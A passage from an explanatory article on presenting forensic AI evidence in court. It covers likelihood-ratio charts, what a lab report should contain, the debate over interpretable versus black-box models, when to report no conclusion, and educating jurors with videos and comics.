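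Morrison and colleagues recommend that conversion charts list odds rather than probabilities, because the reader can then see that each row is multiplied by the same number. Odds also leave room for small priors. Some experimenters have used charts that list prior probabilities in steps of five percentage points. With a likelihood ratio of 200, the first row above zero would go from 5% to 91%, so the chart would leave out every case in which the evidence left serious doubt. Conversion charts haven't improved people's answers so far, but the ones with poor results listed probabilities.

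### What else the report should contain

A reader can't assess the 200 without knowing how the laboratory obtained it. These are invented entries for the face comparison:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Tool and version | Program name, version 4.2, default settings |
| Input quality | Dim still from a high camera, face turned slightly to the left |
| Propositions | The man is the defendant, or he is another man |
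| Relevant population | Men aged 18 to 35 from the area, excluding the defendant's relatives |
| Test data | 1,000 same-man and 100,000 different-man pairs, each with one good photograph and one poor still; the test stills were slightly brighter than the one in this case |
| Largest ratio the tests can support | About 1,700 |
| Whether the examiner saw the score | No; the examiner recorded an opinion first |
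| What would change the result | A brother of similar age, or a suspect whom police found by face search, would lower the ratio; recalibrating on different subsets of the test pairs gave 150 to 260 |

The limit of 1,700 assumes that the different-man pairs came from 10,000 men. If no man appears twice, 10,000 men make only 5,000 pairs, and the rule of three then supports a ratio of at most about 5,000 / 3. The recalibration follows a suggestion in *From understanding to justifying* that laboratories with enough data repeat the comparison on several subsets to reduce the effect of an unlucky sample.

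A laboratory that records the version number of its software can find the reports it needs to correct if an error is discovered years later. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a coding mistake in DNA software that affected the statistics in up to 60 cases in Queensland.

### Should courts require interpretable models?

Garrett and Rudin argue in *The Right to a Glass Box* (2024) that criminal courts should presume in favour of "glass box" AI, whose workings people can fully understand. The government would have to justify using anything else. They had already called for a right to interpretable forensic AI in *Interpretable algorithmic forensics* (2023).

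Garrett, a law professor, and Rudin, a computer scientist, reject the common assumption that black boxes are more accurate, pointing to research in which interpretable models did better. They expect black boxes to do worse in criminal justice because the data contain many errors, which lawyers and judges can't detect if they can't follow the model.

Their main forensic example is a DNA mixture program that New York City's medical examiner used. A federal judge ordered the office to disclose the source code, which exposed concerns about the program's accuracy, and it was later withdrawn. In 2019 a state judge ruled that relying on it had been an error. This is a strong argument for disclosure, but a weaker one for banning complex models. Swofford and Champod note that a program can be a black box because its developers keep it secret or because it is too complex for anyone to follow. Publishing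 the code solves the first problem, but it wouldn't make a face-comparison neural network understandable.

Babic and Cohen (2023) reply that interpretable models can be useful but involve real trade-offs in performance. They don't think a black box with an explanation added afterwards is a good substitute, and they call such explanations "insincere-by-design".

*From understanding to justifying*, which comes largely from the Netherlands Forensic Institute, questions whether courts need to understand the model at all. People rely on weather forecasts without knowing the physics, because they have good reasons to think the forecasts reliable. For a face program, those reasons would include:

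- tests and calibration on images like those in the case
- the well-established fact that faces identify people
- outside scrutiny, published standards and qualified operators

The article's counterexample is a 2016 algorithm that supposedly recognised criminals from their faces with about 90% accuracy. Its developers could have explained its answers by pointing to features such as the curve of the nose, but that wouldn't have made the answers believable. No sound theory links faces to crime, and the "criminal" photographs came from the police while the others came from the web.

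But that example also shows that a test can miss a hidden flaw. In a better-known case, a model distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Test photographs with the same pattern would not have exposed the mistake, but examining how the model worked could have. The article also says that a judge may have only a few signs of reliability to go on, and that there is no objective way to weigh them.

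It is not yet known whether an interpretable model can match a neural network on poor video. Garrett and Rudin rely on research about AI in general, while according to the Dutch article most forensic fields have no explainable model suitable for producing likelihood ratios. Developers could settle the question for faces by running both kinds of model on the same pairs and comparing Cllr. Until they do, excluding neural networks would often leave the court with an examiner's visual judgement, which nobody can fully inspect either. Garrett and Rudin's proposed presumption is reasonable if strong test results can overcome it. One judge whom Swofford and Champod interviewed took a stricter view, arguing that "the law depends on reason, not on assumptions", and would have excluded software whose design nobody could understand.

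### When to report no conclusion

Suppose the man in the video is wearing a mask, and nobody has tested the program on masked faces. The program may still return a score, and a conversion based on unmasked faces may still turn it into 200. According to *From understanding to justifying*, a likelihood ratio isn't meaningful unless the calibration and test data represent the case. The laboratory then has no strength of support to report, and should say so:

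> "We do not report a result from the software, because we have no tests of it on masked faces. This favours neither side."

"No conclusion" here means that the evidential value of the software's result is unknown, which is different from "inconclusive". An examiner who answers "inconclusive" has compared the items, and tests can show which proposition that answer supports.

A strict rule would stop every laboratory from reporting results because, as the same article acknowledges, test data never match a case perfectly. Laboratories therefore need to find out which differences matter and set their limits in advance. They should also decide whether a case falls within those limits before running the software. Otherwise, they could withhold only the results that hurt the side that hired them.

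Abstaining could also deprive a defendant of a helpful result. The laboratory can reduce that risk by collecting suitable test images or, if that is impossible, by giving both sides the score with a warning that its strength as evidence is unknown. It shouldn't instead offer the opinion of an examiner who hasn't been tested on masked faces.

### Warnings, videos and comics for jurors

A judge can warn jurors that machines make mistakes, but jurors can't tell from a general warning how much weight to give a ratio of 200. Teaching them to use the ratio is harder, and an expert's explanation barely helped in the video experiment described earlier.

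Teaching jurors to recognise bad testimony looks more promising. In *A Forensic Science Informational Video Can Help Mock Jurors*, LaBat, Goldfarb and colleagues showed people a short video before a mock trial with fingerprint evidence. Viewers were better at telling low-quality from high-quality testimony, and they didn't become suspicious of fingerprints in general. Jurors probably find it easier to notice that an expert has claimed too much than to multiply odds.

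Forensic scientists at the University of Dundee tried comics instead and published the results in 2025. In their online mock murder trial, 106 people watched actors give expert testimony about DNA and the way a person walked. The defendant's DNA was on a light switch in the victim's house. After the testimony, many participants were unsure whether someone else could have carried it there. They then read a comic that showed DNA passing between people through a handshake, and began to suggest that an acquaintance who worked at the house had transferred it.

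Many participants liked the comic, though some found it patronising or out of place in a murder trial. The study had no comparison group that received the same information in another form, and the researchers had deliberately made the DNA testimony fast and technical, so clearer expert testimony might have worked as well as the comic. The comic taught people that DNA can be transferred, but not how probable transfer was in this case.

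It also did not solve the problem of the ratio. After hearing that something was "a billion times more likely", one participant wanted to know how likely it had been to begin with, and whether it might still be only 2% likely. An expert could have answered with a table of odds.
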